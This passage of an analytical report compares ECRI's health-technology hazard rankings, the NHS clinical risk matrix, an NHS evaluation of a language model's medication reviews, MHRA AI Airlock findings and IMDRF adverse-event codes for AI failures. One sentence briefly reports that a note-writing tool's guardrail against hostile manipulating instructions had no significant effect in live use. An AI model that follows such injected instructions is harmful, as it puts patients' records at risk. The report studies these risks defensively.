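ECRI's experts also say that chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor-quality medical supplies and invented body parts. ECRI's public account doesn't make clear how many of these examples came from its own tests. It also doesn't identify the chatbot that gave the electrode advice, or give the number of questions and repeats, the share of wrong answers or the grading method. The examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often they happen or whether a newer model would repeat them.

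Other researchers have published figures of this kind. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, describes a study that asked several chatbots sets of ten questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half the answers were poor, but the researchers wrote the questions to push the models toward misinformation, so this is not the error rate for ordinary questions. They also ran the tests in February 2025, on models that are now old. Still, anyone who knows the questions and the date can see these limits and could run the same test on a current model.

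ECRI mostly recommends that people use chatbots carefully. It advises patients and clinicians to learn what the tools can't do and to verify answers with a knowledgeable source. It advises health systems to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools regularly. Schabacker suggests putting the same question to several chatbots. If their answers differ, something is wrong, but they may also agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistake from similar training data.

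### Chatbots and feeding tubes compared

The fifth hazard on the list, misconnected tubing, is a useful comparison because it is old, physical and well understood. Many hospital tubes and syringes share a screw-on connector called a Luer lock. A feeding tube can therefore fit an intravenous line, and a nurse can connect the two by mistake. ECRI reports that patients have died after liquid food entered their veins. Two safer designs are ENFit, which fits only feeding equipment, and NRFit, which fits only lines for spinal and epidural drugs. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* notes that hospitals in many parts of the world use these connectors widely, but that adoption in the United States remains low.

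The table scores both hazards on the six criteria, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are invented for illustration. ECRI doesn't publish scores, whereas England's health service has a numerical scale for severity and likelihood.

| Criterion | Chatbot misuse | Score | Tubing misconnections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Anything from no effect to serious injury; ECRI's summary cites no deaths | 3 | Known deaths | 5 |
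| Frequency | Over 40 million people ask daily; unknown share come to harm | 3 | Known cases, but ECRI gives no rate | 2 |
| Breadth | Patients and staff almost everywhere | 5 | Many hospitals, but one patient at a time | 3 |
| Insidiousness | A wrong answer sounds like an expert's | 5 | The wrong tube fits, but staff can trace the line | 3 |
| Public profile | Heavy press coverage | 5 | Familiar problem with little news value | 2 |
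| Preventability | Training and checking, with no complete fix | 2 | Connectors that fit only the right line | 5 |
| **Total** | | **23** | | **20** |

Chatbots rank higher if every criterion has equal weight. Without public profile, the two hazards tie at 18, and a one-point change in either one's frequency score would decide the order. Frequency is also the criterion on which ECRI offers the least data for either hazard. If public profile is included and preventability counts double, they tie at 25. Other scores are defensible, and small changes that no published evidence rules out are enough to reverse the order.

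ECRI could defend its choice on grounds of timing. Tubing misconnections are an old danger with a known remedy, while chatbots spread through health care within a few years, and early attention might prevent bad habits. But many US hospitals have not bought the remedy for misconnections, even though it is on sale, perhaps because the hazard gets too little attention. ECRI holds that an engineering fix that removes a hazard is always better than training that only warns of it. By that standard, a hospital that still uses the old connectors would probably do more good by replacing them first.

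### The separate list of patient safety concerns

In March 2026 ECRI also ranked AI first in its top ten patient safety concerns, a separate list that it compiles with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a medication-safety organization it acquired in 2020. The top entry on the hazard list is about general chatbots that anyone might consult, while the top entry on the concerns list, "Navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma", is about AI that health care organizations use to interpret symptoms and clinical data. ECRI worries that clinicians will trust these tools too much and miss diagnoses, or make late or wrong ones.

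The concerns list covers the whole health system. In 2026, reduced access to rural care is second and rising rates of preventable acute disease are third. The list also includes inadequate pain management for women and long waits in emergency departments. AI has also risen on this list, from fourth in 2024, when it shared an entry with other new technology, to second in 2025 and first in 2026. The 2025 entry was insufficient governance of AI, and nearly the same topic was fifth on the technology hazards list a year earlier.

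ECRI uses a similar method for its list of patient safety concerns, but the public and ECRI's members can nominate topics alongside the staff, according to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026). A team of experts then judges each topic on severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness and profile. Preventability is not a criterion here, so the list can include problems that no hospital can prevent, such as federal funding cuts, which rank fourth.

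AI's first place on both lists in one year is better understood as one organization's view applied to two subjects than as independent confirmation that AI is the greatest danger. Both lists draw on problem reports to ECRI and its partners, and ECRI acknowledges a weakness in that evidence. The fifth concern is that staff fail to recognize and report harm, and the eighth is that a culture of blame hinders learning. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* adds that blame discourages workers from reporting safety problems. AI errors that staff do not recognize, or are afraid to report, therefore do not reach the people who compile the lists.

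### Objections to the ranking

Outsiders can't check the order of the hazard list, including the decision to rank chatbots above computer outages, because ECRI publishes its criteria but no scores, weights or vote counts. ECRI states that the topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or those with the most severe consequences, and that the report "reflects our judgment about which risks should be given attention now". JD Supra, a legal commentary site, quoted nearly the same words from the 2022 edition, so this is a long-standing policy that wasn't created for chatbots.

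Headlines tend to omit this qualification. Southwick's article called chatbots the "most dangerous" hazard, and Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* described their misuse as the most significant health technology risk. ECRI encouraged this in its press release by presenting the list as the year's "most significant health technology hazards". A reader who sees only the release could easily conclude that ECRI had measured the harm from each hazard and found that chatbots caused the most.

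Publicity is harder to defend as a criterion. It makes some sense for ECRI's audience, because hospitals have to prepare for questions from regulators, accreditors and reporters. But press coverage is a poor guide to injury. It favors new technology over familiar hazards such as dirty water, and ECRI's list generates news stories that can raise a hazard's profile before the next list. ECRI could avoid this by ranking hazards on the other five criteria and noting separately which ones are attracting attention.

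Anyone can read the summary of the hazard report, but the full version, with its details and step-by-step recommendations, is only for members of ECRI's programs. The full report on patient safety concerns is free to download. Restricting the hazard report probably helps pay for ECRI's work, but it leaves patients who consult chatbots at home with a page of warnings and without the detailed advice that member hospitals get. ECRI also offers consulting and evaluations of AI tools, so it may gain business from concern about AI. It describes itself as independent, with strict conflict-of-interest rules.

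Despite these faults, ranking by judgment allows ECRI to act before good data exist. A ranking based on device reports would leave out general chatbots almost entirely. ECRI also gathers some information directly, though this evidence can be weak. In one of its webinars on AI, 7 percent of attendees knew of a case at their own facility in which AI might have contributed to an incident that caused or could have caused harm. The attendees were not a random sample, and the figure may include cases in which AI played no part.

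ECRI notes that some hazards won't apply everywhere and encourages readers to judge them against the same six criteria in their own facilities. For example, a hospital that has already replaced its feeding-tube connectors can rank the fifth hazard lower. If a hospital finds its night staff asking a chatbot about drug doses, it has good reason to keep the first hazard at the top.

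## Severity and likelihood scores in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had safety standards for software since 2009. The standards call for risk scores, which ECRI does not publish for its hazards. The people who make or install a product list what could go wrong, rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, and look up a risk score from 1 to 5 in a table. They must eliminate or reduce any risk that scores 4 or 5. For a new AI tool, the likelihood rating may be little better than a guess, even though the scores look more exact than ECRI's judgments.

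### One standard for makers, another for hospitals

The standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply, respectively, to makers of health software and to the organizations that deploy it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains how they fit together. The maker considers what could go wrong with each of the product's functions and records the answers in a **hazard log**. Each entry lists a hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls that reduce the risk, and the final score. The maker then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe to release. A hospital or general practice reads these documents and does its own assessment, since it may set up the product differently.

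Both sides must appoint a **clinical safety officer**, a senior clinician who is currently registered with a professional body and trained in risk management. The officer oversees the hazard workshops, weighs the evidence and certifies that the product is safe to use.

The method resembles ISO 14971, but makers who have followed that standard must still complete DCB0129 where it applies, according to NHS guidance. The NHS standards cover software such as a drug interaction checker inside a hospital's prescribing system, but not standalone medical device software. They also cover health IT that isn't a medical device, so a plain note-writing tool may fall outside device law and still need a hazard log in England.

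The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England calls compliance mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" these versions. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England will probably use those powers when it revises the standards. A consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

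NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI. Participants in the 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but found enforcement too weak. NHS England's consultation asked whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements.

### The risk matrix

The NHS's *Core Information Standard* gives the matrix on a page updated in July 2026. Here each row is a level of severity and each column a level of likelihood:

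| Severity | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The severity levels combine the injury with the number of patients, and most also have an equivalent for psychological harm:

- **Minor:** One patient has a minor injury that soon heals, or is inconvenienced.
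- **Significant:** One patient has a minor injury that lasts, or several have minor injuries that soon heal.
- **Considerable:** One patient has a severe injury but should recover soon, or several have minor injuries that last.
- **Major:** One patient dies or has a severe, lasting injury, or several have severe injuries but should recover soon.
- **Catastrophic:** Several patients die or have severe, lasting injuries.

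The likelihood levels are defined only in words. "Very high" means that the harm is certain or almost certain, and "high" means that it can reasonably be expected in most cases. "Medium" means "possible". "Low" means that the harm could occur but usually won't, and "very low" means that the possibility is negligible or nearly so.

A risk scored 1 needs no further action. A risk scored 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. A risk scored 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. Risks scored 4 or 5 are unacceptable.

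NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018) applies the procedure to a standard on what children's digital health records should contain. Five people, including a family doctor and a pediatrician, reviewed seven hazards in a three-hour online workshop. One hazard, that important data would be missing or inaccurate, first scored 4. Controls such as prompts for clinicians, training in record-keeping and checks of the patient's identity reduced the score to 3.

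The team said it could not reduce the severity and had already put the likelihood at the lowest level. Only a catastrophic hazard scores 3 at that level, so no further control could have improved the score. The report gives no error rates to support the lower likelihood.

The matrix is also a coarse way to set priorities, because seven of its 25 cells contain a 3. An inconvenience that is almost certain to happen gets the same score as a nearly negligible chance of several deaths, so a manager who can fix only one of them can't use the score to choose.

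Scores from different organizations may not be comparable either. Safehand, a company that trains safety officers, complains in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that the NHS template never makes clear which "existing controls" count toward the initial score. One hospital might count its staff's normal checks in the initial score, while another adds them later as a new control. The second would appear to have reduced the risk more, even if both ended up with the same safeguards.

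### Scoring a missing medicine

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists hazards a hospital should consider before adopting an AI note-writing tool. They include missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and late output. The tool might record a diagnosis as confirmed when the patient had only raised it as a possibility. It may also be less accurate for people with some accents or with speech impairments. The guidance also warns of automation bias, yet one of its main controls is for users to review and approve every output before anyone acts on it.

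If a patient tells her GP that she takes a blood thinner and the tool leaves it out of the note, another doctor who relies on that note could prescribe an anti-inflammatory painkiller that causes a severe internal bleed. If the tool instead adds a medicine she doesn't take, a doctor could withhold a drug she needs because the two seem to clash. Either error could kill one patient, so the severity is major.

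If the safety officer rates the likelihood as "medium", the score before the GP's review of the draft is 3. A rating of "high" would make it 4, which is unacceptable. The officer then counts the review as a control. If that lowers the likelihood to "very low", the score falls to 2. If the officer expects GPs to be in a hurry and lowers the likelihood only to "low", the score stays at 3 and the practice has to look for further controls. The officer can assign any of these ratings without measurements of the tool or the GPs.

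Numbers would make the assumptions visible. Let $e$ be the share of notes with a wrong or missing medicine, $m$ the share of those errors that the GP misses, and $h$ the share of missed errors that lead to serious harm:

$$P(\text{serious harm per note}) = e \times m \times h$$

Take invented values of one in 200 for $e$, one in 10 for $m$ and one in 1,000 for $h$. The chance of serious harm is then one in 2 million per note. But the definitions of likelihood don't specify whether it applies to a note, a practice or the whole country, and the choice changes the score:

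| Scope of the estimate | Chance of serious harm | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One note | 1 in 2 million | Very low | 2 |
| One practice in a year (20,000 notes) | About 1 in 100 | Low | 3 |
| All practices in a year (10 million notes) | Over 99 percent | Very high | 5 |

With these numbers, about five patients a year would come to serious harm nationally. If GPs missed half of the errors instead of a tenth, the number would rise to 25, yet every score in the table could stay the same. The matrix can therefore fail to show a fivefold increase in harm, while a change of scope alone moves the same tool from tolerable to unacceptable.

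### What an NHS study of medicine reviews measured

Better estimates have to come from tests on real patients' records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find problems with patients' medicines and suggest what to do about them. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so newer models may perform better. The model received coded health records without doctors' free-text notes and could not look anything up.

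The records came from a database of more than 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers selected 300 patients, deliberately including many with complex needs or risky prescriptions, and excluded 23 because of poor data. One experienced clinician judged the model's output for the remaining 277.

The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 others. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct remedy for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 it correctly cleared, the model was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 47 percent.

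The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Failures | Example of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence despite uncertainty | 51 | Advice to withhold methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting a specialist about the risk of relapse |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advice to restart four kinds of medicine in a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier |
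| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | A warning about duplicate ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Factual errors | 25 | A heart medicine described as an opioid |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advice to stop a contraceptive before discussing an alternative |

Factual errors made up only 14 percent of the failures. Access to a drug database might have prevented many of these, but it would not have helped the model recognize that a frail patient's care had different goals. More complete records might have, since the coded data often lacked such context.

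### From graded failures to likelihoods

An experienced clinician also used the World Health Organization (WHO) scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death to grade the harm that would probably follow if someone carried out the model's advice without checking it. The clinician graded 48.3 percent of the failures as causing no harm, 43.5 percent as mild and 7.5 percent as moderate. In the one potentially severe failure, the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. The clinician graded none as likely to cause death.

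A safety officer could replace some of the guesswork with such results. In the study, roughly 40 to 50 of every 1,000 patients had moderate or severe failures. If a pharmacist caught 90% of them, 4 or 5 would get through, but 20 to 25 would if the pharmacist caught only half. The officer would still need to measure what share of errors the pharmacist catches, perhaps with test cases that contain known mistakes.

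The officer would also have to adjust for differences between the study's patients and the hospital's. A third of the 300 patients came from a group with known prescribing risks, but that group made up only about 4 percent of the pool the researchers drew from. A hospital with healthier patients should expect fewer failures. Normand and colleagues found that the model scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 for patients with up to four medicines, but 0.65 for those with 15 or more.

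The WHO grades also do not correspond directly to the NHS levels. The study's "moderate" grade includes both harm that needs extra treatment and permanent harm, which could be anything from significant to major in the matrix. The WHO grades describe harm to one patient at a time, whereas the NHS levels rise when harm affects several patients.

Showing that a harm is rare requires a much larger sample. Even if the 277 patients had been a random sample, finding no deaths among them would be compatible with a true death rate of about one in 90. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 reviews without a death.

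The clinician's judgments may also have been too favorable, because the model's answers were visible during the review. To check, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. When it cleared a patient on the first run, it did so again in only 62.9 percent of later runs. From such figures they calculated that its accuracy at detecting whether there was a problem should have been at most 87.8 percent, but the clinician's verdicts had put it at 95.7 percent. They attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to favor an answer one has already seen. GPs who check AI-written notes are exposed to the same bias.

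### What the AI Airlock found about monitoring

The MHRA has studied how well such checks work through its AI Airlock, a program in which developers and the regulator test how device rules work for real AI products. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four case studies from the program's first year. According to the MHRA, the pilot showed that products need to be monitored after release for changes in performance and over-reliance by users.

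The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), one of them, the note-writing tool TORTUS, achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Precision normally means the share of a tool's output that is correct, so about 11 items in 1,000 were wrong. If a note contained 20 such items and the errors were independent, about one note in five would include a mistake. Precision ignores omissions, so leaving a patient's blood thinner out of a note would not lower it.

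Workshop participants warned that users may check less carefully as they come to trust an accurate tool. The MHRA therefore advises makers to treat human review as a safeguard that can weaken over time. Clinicians may be checking less carefully if they spend less time on each draft or make fewer edits. A safety officer who had lowered the likelihood score in the matrix to "very low" because the GP checks each draft might have to raise it a year later, even if the software had not changed.

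Safeguards did not always work as well in real use as in tests before release. One TORTUS safeguard, designed to remove invented content, worked in both simulation and live use. Another, meant to stop people from manipulating the tool with hostile instructions, reduced out-of-scope output in simulation but had no significant effect in live use, where nobody was trying to manipulate the tool. About 39 percent of real notes showed signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose when no guardrails were active, compared with 20 percent when they were. Even the lower figure is high for a product whose legal status depends on that purpose.

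For the other products, it was hard to decide when a change in performance should trigger action. Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue images, detected about 91 percent of cases, but its results varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. For DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions, good average results might hide poor ones for some skin tones. A reliable alarm is difficult to define for Eye2Gene, a tool for rare genetic eye diseases, because it has few patients and many of them lack a confirmed diagnosis. The MHRA concluded that alarms should respond to changes that matter for patients, since a statistically detectable change may be clinically trivial.

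NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool drafts hospital discharge summaries. Its developers track invented content and completeness, and they cannot go ahead with a planned change to the prompt or underlying model if the new version fails on those measures. Some of the scoring is automated, but the Airlock found that using one language model to grade another is not enough on its own.

Participants also proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity, in a table consistent with the DCB and ISO standards, instead of relying on one precision figure. This is a sensible way to make the NHS matrix more useful, provided that the frequencies are measured and given with a unit. Clinicians at the workshops made the fair point that their own notes may not be 99 percent accurate either, so a tool's errors should be compared with those in current practice.

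The Airlock's findings also feed into the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) promised that a framework would follow in 2026. The phase 2 report, updated in July 2026, still listed the commission's recommendations as expected that year. The Airlock's four main recommendations cover software updates, intended purpose, performance measures for diagnostic tests, and accountability for lightly regulated products, but none proposes a new channel for reporting AI incidents.

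Under NHS England's guidance, staff should report problems with note-writing tools through existing channels. Concerns about medical devices go to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and safety incidents go into local systems that feed a national NHS database. Outside researchers can see little of this. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned review of AI incidents in three countries. The researchers could search individual reports from the United States and Australia, but for the UK they had only field safety notices, which can't supply the likelihoods required for the matrix.

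## The international codes for device failures

Counting device failures across hospitals and countries requires reports that describe the same failure in the same way. If one nurse writes that the software "missed" a pneumonia and another writes that it "gave a normal result", a search for either phrase would find only one of the reports. IMDRF created its codes to solve this problem. The person who files a report still writes a narrative, but also picks standard terms from a fixed list, and each term has a code that a computer can count.

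According to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology and Coding Working Group* (2025), the group that developed the codes began work in 2015 and had published the full set by 2020. It designed them for devices of every kind, from hip implants to blood tubes, and only a few codes mention AI.

### Seven lists of terms

The terms are divided into seven lists, called annexes, each covering a different question about the event. *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (IMDRF, 2026), a guide for device makers and hospitals, asks for at least one code from every list. If nobody knows the answer yet, the coder enters a placeholder.

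| Annex | Subject | Question | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Device problem | What problem did people observe with the device? | A26 |
| B | Type of investigation | How did the maker investigate, or how will it? | B21 |
| C | Investigation findings | What did the investigation find? | C21 |
| D | Investigation conclusion | What was the root cause? | D16 |
| E | Signs and symptoms | What symptoms or conditions did the event cause? | E2401 |
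| F | Health impact | What were the consequences for the patient? | F24 |
| G | Component | Which part of the device was involved? | G07003 |

A maker who knows only the device's name can therefore file a correctly coded report. The placeholders at least show that the information is missing, whereas an empty field might mean someone forgot to fill it in. The maker can't use B21, C21 or D16 in the final report, when the investigation is supposed to be over.

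Each list is a hierarchy. Code A0908 means an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result, and the more specific terms below it include false negative (A090803) and false positive (A090804). Coders should pick the most specific term that fits. An analyst can then count false negatives alone or everything under A0908, including reports with too little detail for a narrower term.

The device problem code should describe what people saw, without speculation about the cause. IMDRF gives the example of a device that sounds its low-battery alarm and shuts down, although someone charged it that morning. The coder should record that the battery ran down too early and that the device shut down unexpectedly, but leave out the alarm because it worked properly.

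### Who uses the codes

Manufacturers in the European Union have had to use the device-problem codes in their incident reports since January 1, 2020, according to MedTech Europe's *International nomenclature implementation in European incident reporting with medical devices*. Regulators in Britain, Australia and the United States also use the codes (Casus Consulting, 2026). Emergo by UL, another consultancy, found that every IMDRF member except China and Russia had fully implemented them, though members rate their own progress. Local rules still differ. Some regulators require certain codes in the first report, and some want the most relevant code marked in each group.

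The FDA has its own numbers for the same terms. Each FDA code corresponds to exactly one IMDRF code, according to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, and makers who report electronically can enter either. The FDA numbers have two to four digits and don't reflect the hierarchy, so a researcher who has only the FDA numbers needs the mapping to IMDRF codes to see which terms belong together. The FDA no longer creates new codes when makers ask for them and instead sends those requests to IMDRF.

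### The chest X-ray example

The last of the 20 worked examples in IMDRF's guide is about AI. A hospital uses software that checks chest X-rays for early signs of pneumonia and moves suspected cases up the queue. The software fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The patient is diagnosed and treated late, deteriorates, and goes into intensive care.

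The maker then studies the device's data and information from the hospital. It finds that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had therefore learned to treat certain cloudy areas, common in people with COPD, as normal variation instead of possible pneumonia. IMDRF codes the case as follows:

| Subject | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | A090803, false negative result | The software didn't flag a real pneumonia |
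| Component | G02008, computer software | The fault was in the software |
| Type of investigation | B24, event history log review; B15, analysis of information from a user or third party | The maker studied device data and information from the hospital |
| Findings | C1010, AI training or validation problem identified | The software mistook signs of pneumonia for normal variation |
| Conclusion | D19, cause traced to AI training or validation process | The training data under-represented elderly patients with other illnesses |
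| Symptoms | E0733, pneumonia | The delay made the pneumonia worse |
| Health impact | F13, misdiagnosis; F04, delayed diagnosis; F05, delayed treatment; F30, disease progression; F07, exacerbation of an existing condition | The missed case led to late care and a sicker patient |

Most of these choices are straightforward, but the health codes require judgment. IMDRF tells coders not to use Annex E for conditions that existed before the event, so COPD has no code. The patient also already had pneumonia when the software missed it, but IMDRF codes the pneumonia because the delay made the symptoms worse. A stricter coder could leave it out.

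IMDRF also advises against choosing several health-impact codes if one implies another. A missed diagnosis that someone later corrects is always a delayed diagnosis, so another coder might drop F04. None of the five codes records that the patient needed intensive care, although this is the clearest sign of how serious the case was. An analyst who wanted to rank failures by harm would have to read the narrative.

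### AI codes that depend on an investigation

Only two codes in the example mention AI, and the maker can enter them only after investigating. The first report would probably contain codes for the false negative, the software component and the harm to the patient, with placeholders in all three investigation fields. Those codes would be the same if the software had used handwritten rules instead of machine learning.

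The definitions of C1010 and D19 hardly differ, so a report with both codes contains little more information than a report with one. CISMeF's *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified*, an entry in a catalog of medical terms at Rouen University Hospital, gives the FDA's definition of C1010 (FDA code 4249) as a problem "associated with the training and/or validation of artificial intelligence". D19 (FDA code 4320) covers a problem that investigators traced to the training process or its data, according to CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*.

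Neither code records which patients the software failed. IMDRF keeps the conclusions in Annex D broad because it doesn't want a term for every stage of design and manufacture. D19 therefore covers data with too few elderly patients, mislabeled scans and a badly designed validation study, and a reader can tell them apart only from the report's narrative.

Tracing an error to the training data also takes more than one case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the X-ray software misses 10 percent of pneumonias overall, and a hospital finds that it missed 3 of 10 in patients with COPD. Even if the software worked equally well for everyone, it would miss 3 or more in a group of 10 about 7 percent of the time. The maker would need many more scans from patients with COPD to be sure of a pattern, and hospitals may be slow to share them.

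If the maker can't get the evidence, it may have to enter D15, "cause not established". IMDRF's guide gives the example of a dialysis machine that failed to warn of air in the line. Nobody returned the machine or its logs, so the guide uses D15. An AI failure coded this way would not receive an AI code.

A count of D19 reports therefore depends on how thoroughly makers investigate. Suppose one company's software has 50 failures due to poor training data and the company traces 40 of them to that cause, while a competitor traces only 10 of its 200. A search for D19 would find four times as many reports for the first company, even though it had a quarter as many of these failures.

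### The missing software update

At the end of the X-ray case, IMDRF adds that the fault appeared only in version 2.3 of the software, after an update intended to improve detection of other conditions. No code in the example's table records this.

This omission matters because the update is the best clue to what went wrong. If the training data had always lacked elderly patients with COPD, that gap alone would not explain why the problem appeared with version 2.3. The maker may have retrained the model on different data, or improved its performance on other diseases in a way that made it worse on pneumonia. Either way, a hospital would want to know whether the previous version was safer.

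One possible code is number 2881 in the FDA's system, "Application program version or upgrade problem", which covers problems with "installing updates to a software system" that affect how a device performs, according to CISMeF's *Application Program Version or Upgrade Problem*. Whether it fits is debatable, because the wording suggests a failed installation, whereas version 2.3 may have installed correctly and then read X-rays badly. IMDRF also wants device-problem codes to reflect what people observed at the time, which at the hospital was a missed pneumonia.

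Still, IMDRF allows several device-problem codes in one report, and adding the upgrade term would have let analysts search for failures that followed an update. If makers follow the example, they will mention the update only in the narrative. Makers of AI devices can update their models often, so omitting the term could hide a common kind of failure.

### Terms for four common AI failures

There appears to be no dedicated IMDRF term for a decline in performance, invented content, over-reliance by users or unequal performance across groups of patients. A coder has to use the nearest general term:

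| Failure | Nearest existing terms | What the code doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance decline | False negative or false positive result | That errors have become more frequent |
| Invented content | Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result | That the statement had no basis in the input |
| Over-reliance | Use of device problem; human-device interface problem | That the user trusted a wrong output |
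| Unequal performance | C1010 and D19, if investigators trace it to training | Which patients had worse results |

The two terms for over-reliance also appear in the World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-11, which has a similar list of device problems, according to Find-A-Code's *Aspects of incidents related to devices*. The terms are broad enough to cover both a nurse who presses the wrong button and a radiologist who stops looking because the software found nothing. These problems need different remedies, since a better button might help the nurse but not the radiologist.

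Codes for performance decline and unequal performance would be harder still to apply, because neither problem can be identified from a single event. One missed pneumonia isn't enough to show that the software is getting worse or that it fails more often for old people. Someone has to compare many cases, including ones the software got right, which incident reports rarely include. A maker that found a decline through its own monitoring could use such a code, but a hospital reporting one patient's case usually couldn't.

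Invented content is easier to observe, because a doctor can compare an AI-written note with a recording of the consultation and see what the tool made up. Over-reliance is sometimes easier to observe too, since a clinician can say whether the software's output influenced the decision. The lack of a term for these two failures seems harder to justify.

### The yearly revision

IMDRF revises the codes once a year. Regulators and organizations such as professional associations and device makers can propose changes until September 1, and the new version comes out the following March. Individuals can't submit proposals, according to IMDRF's request page, *Adverse Events Terminology*, so a doctor who notices a missing term has to persuade an organization to ask for it. A term requested a day late can't appear for another 18 months.

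IMDRF received 380 requests for the March 2026 release and accepted 128 changes, according to its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*. The year before, it received only 140 requests. Boldrick and Pugh (2025) report in *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* that these requests came from five national regulators, two industry associations and three manufacturers. IMDRF rejected a disproportionate share of those from industry.

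The figure of 128 understates how much the 2026 release changed. In its release notes, IMDRF (2026) lists 40 new terms, 171 modified ones and 4 retired ones, or 215 changes in all. The lower total seems to leave out 85 modified symptom terms and 2 retired conclusions.

None of the 40 new terms appears to name a kind of AI failure. IMDRF added no device problems or conclusions. The two new findings belong to group C19, and one of them, C1902, means that investigators ruled out a device problem. The other additions are 28 symptoms, 4 health impacts, 4 components and 2 types of investigation. IMDRF revised the term for false positives but did not change C1010 or D19.

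The 2025 release had 36 new terms. Nineteen were symptoms and seven were types of investigation, which leaves at most ten that could describe a device fault or its cause. Boldrick and Pugh don't mention any that concern AI.

D19 is older than both releases. FDA's *Coding Resources for Medical Device Reports* dates the previous code, D18, to March 2021, and Oracle's *IMDRF 2023 updates* lists D20 and D21 as new in March 2023. IMDRF therefore probably added D19 in 2022, before chatbots and AI note-writers became common in health care. That may explain why the AI codes cover training and validation rather than what a generative product writes.

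### Arguments over adding AI terms

The main argument against adding many AI terms is that a vocabulary must stay reasonably stable to be useful. If IMDRF split false negatives into AI and non-AI versions, a drop in the old category might mean only that coders had moved to the new one. New terms can also be short-lived. IMDRF added two conclusions, D1401 and D1402 (IMDRF, 2024), and retired both in 2026. Analysts tracking a trend over those years have to decide how to classify reports that used those codes.

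Using general terms instead of separate AI terms also makes it easier to compare AI with the alternatives. A patient with an undiagnosed infection is in the same danger whether a neural network or a laboratory test missed it. Both failures have the code A090803, so a regulator can review them together and ask which tests miss the most serious cases.

IMDRF already lets makers who need more detail create their own terms below the official ones for internal use. The maker of the X-ray software could track "false negative after update" and "false negative in a patient with COPD", then report both as A090803. This works well inside one company, but regulators don't see the finer categories, and two makers with the same problem may never find out that they share it.

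IMDRF says it wants the codes to keep up with innovation, but they lag behind its own guidance on AI. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate chapters on monitoring and on performance in real use. According to iTeh Standards' *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning lists unwanted bias and the testing of trained models among the topics that can create risks. Makers may therefore have to consider a hazard before they sell a device, yet have no code for it when it harms someone.

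The case for adding codes is weaker where reporters wrote down the relevant facts, because language models can now search thousands of narratives. But a code list also reminds reporters which facts to look for. If the form included a question about whether the user had relied on an incorrect output, more people would think to find out.

A few new terms would probably bring most of the benefit without splitting the existing counts. The most useful would be a component term for a machine-learned model. IMDRF tells coders to choose the most specific term available, yet its AI example uses "computer software", so there is presumably no narrower term for AI. A maker could use the new term to identify the device as AI in the first report, before any investigation, and still give the failure its general code. IMDRF could also add terms for invented content under incorrect results and for over-reliance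 under use problems. Analysts could still include these in the broader totals, as they do with false negatives now.

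## What FDA adverse event reports on AI devices show

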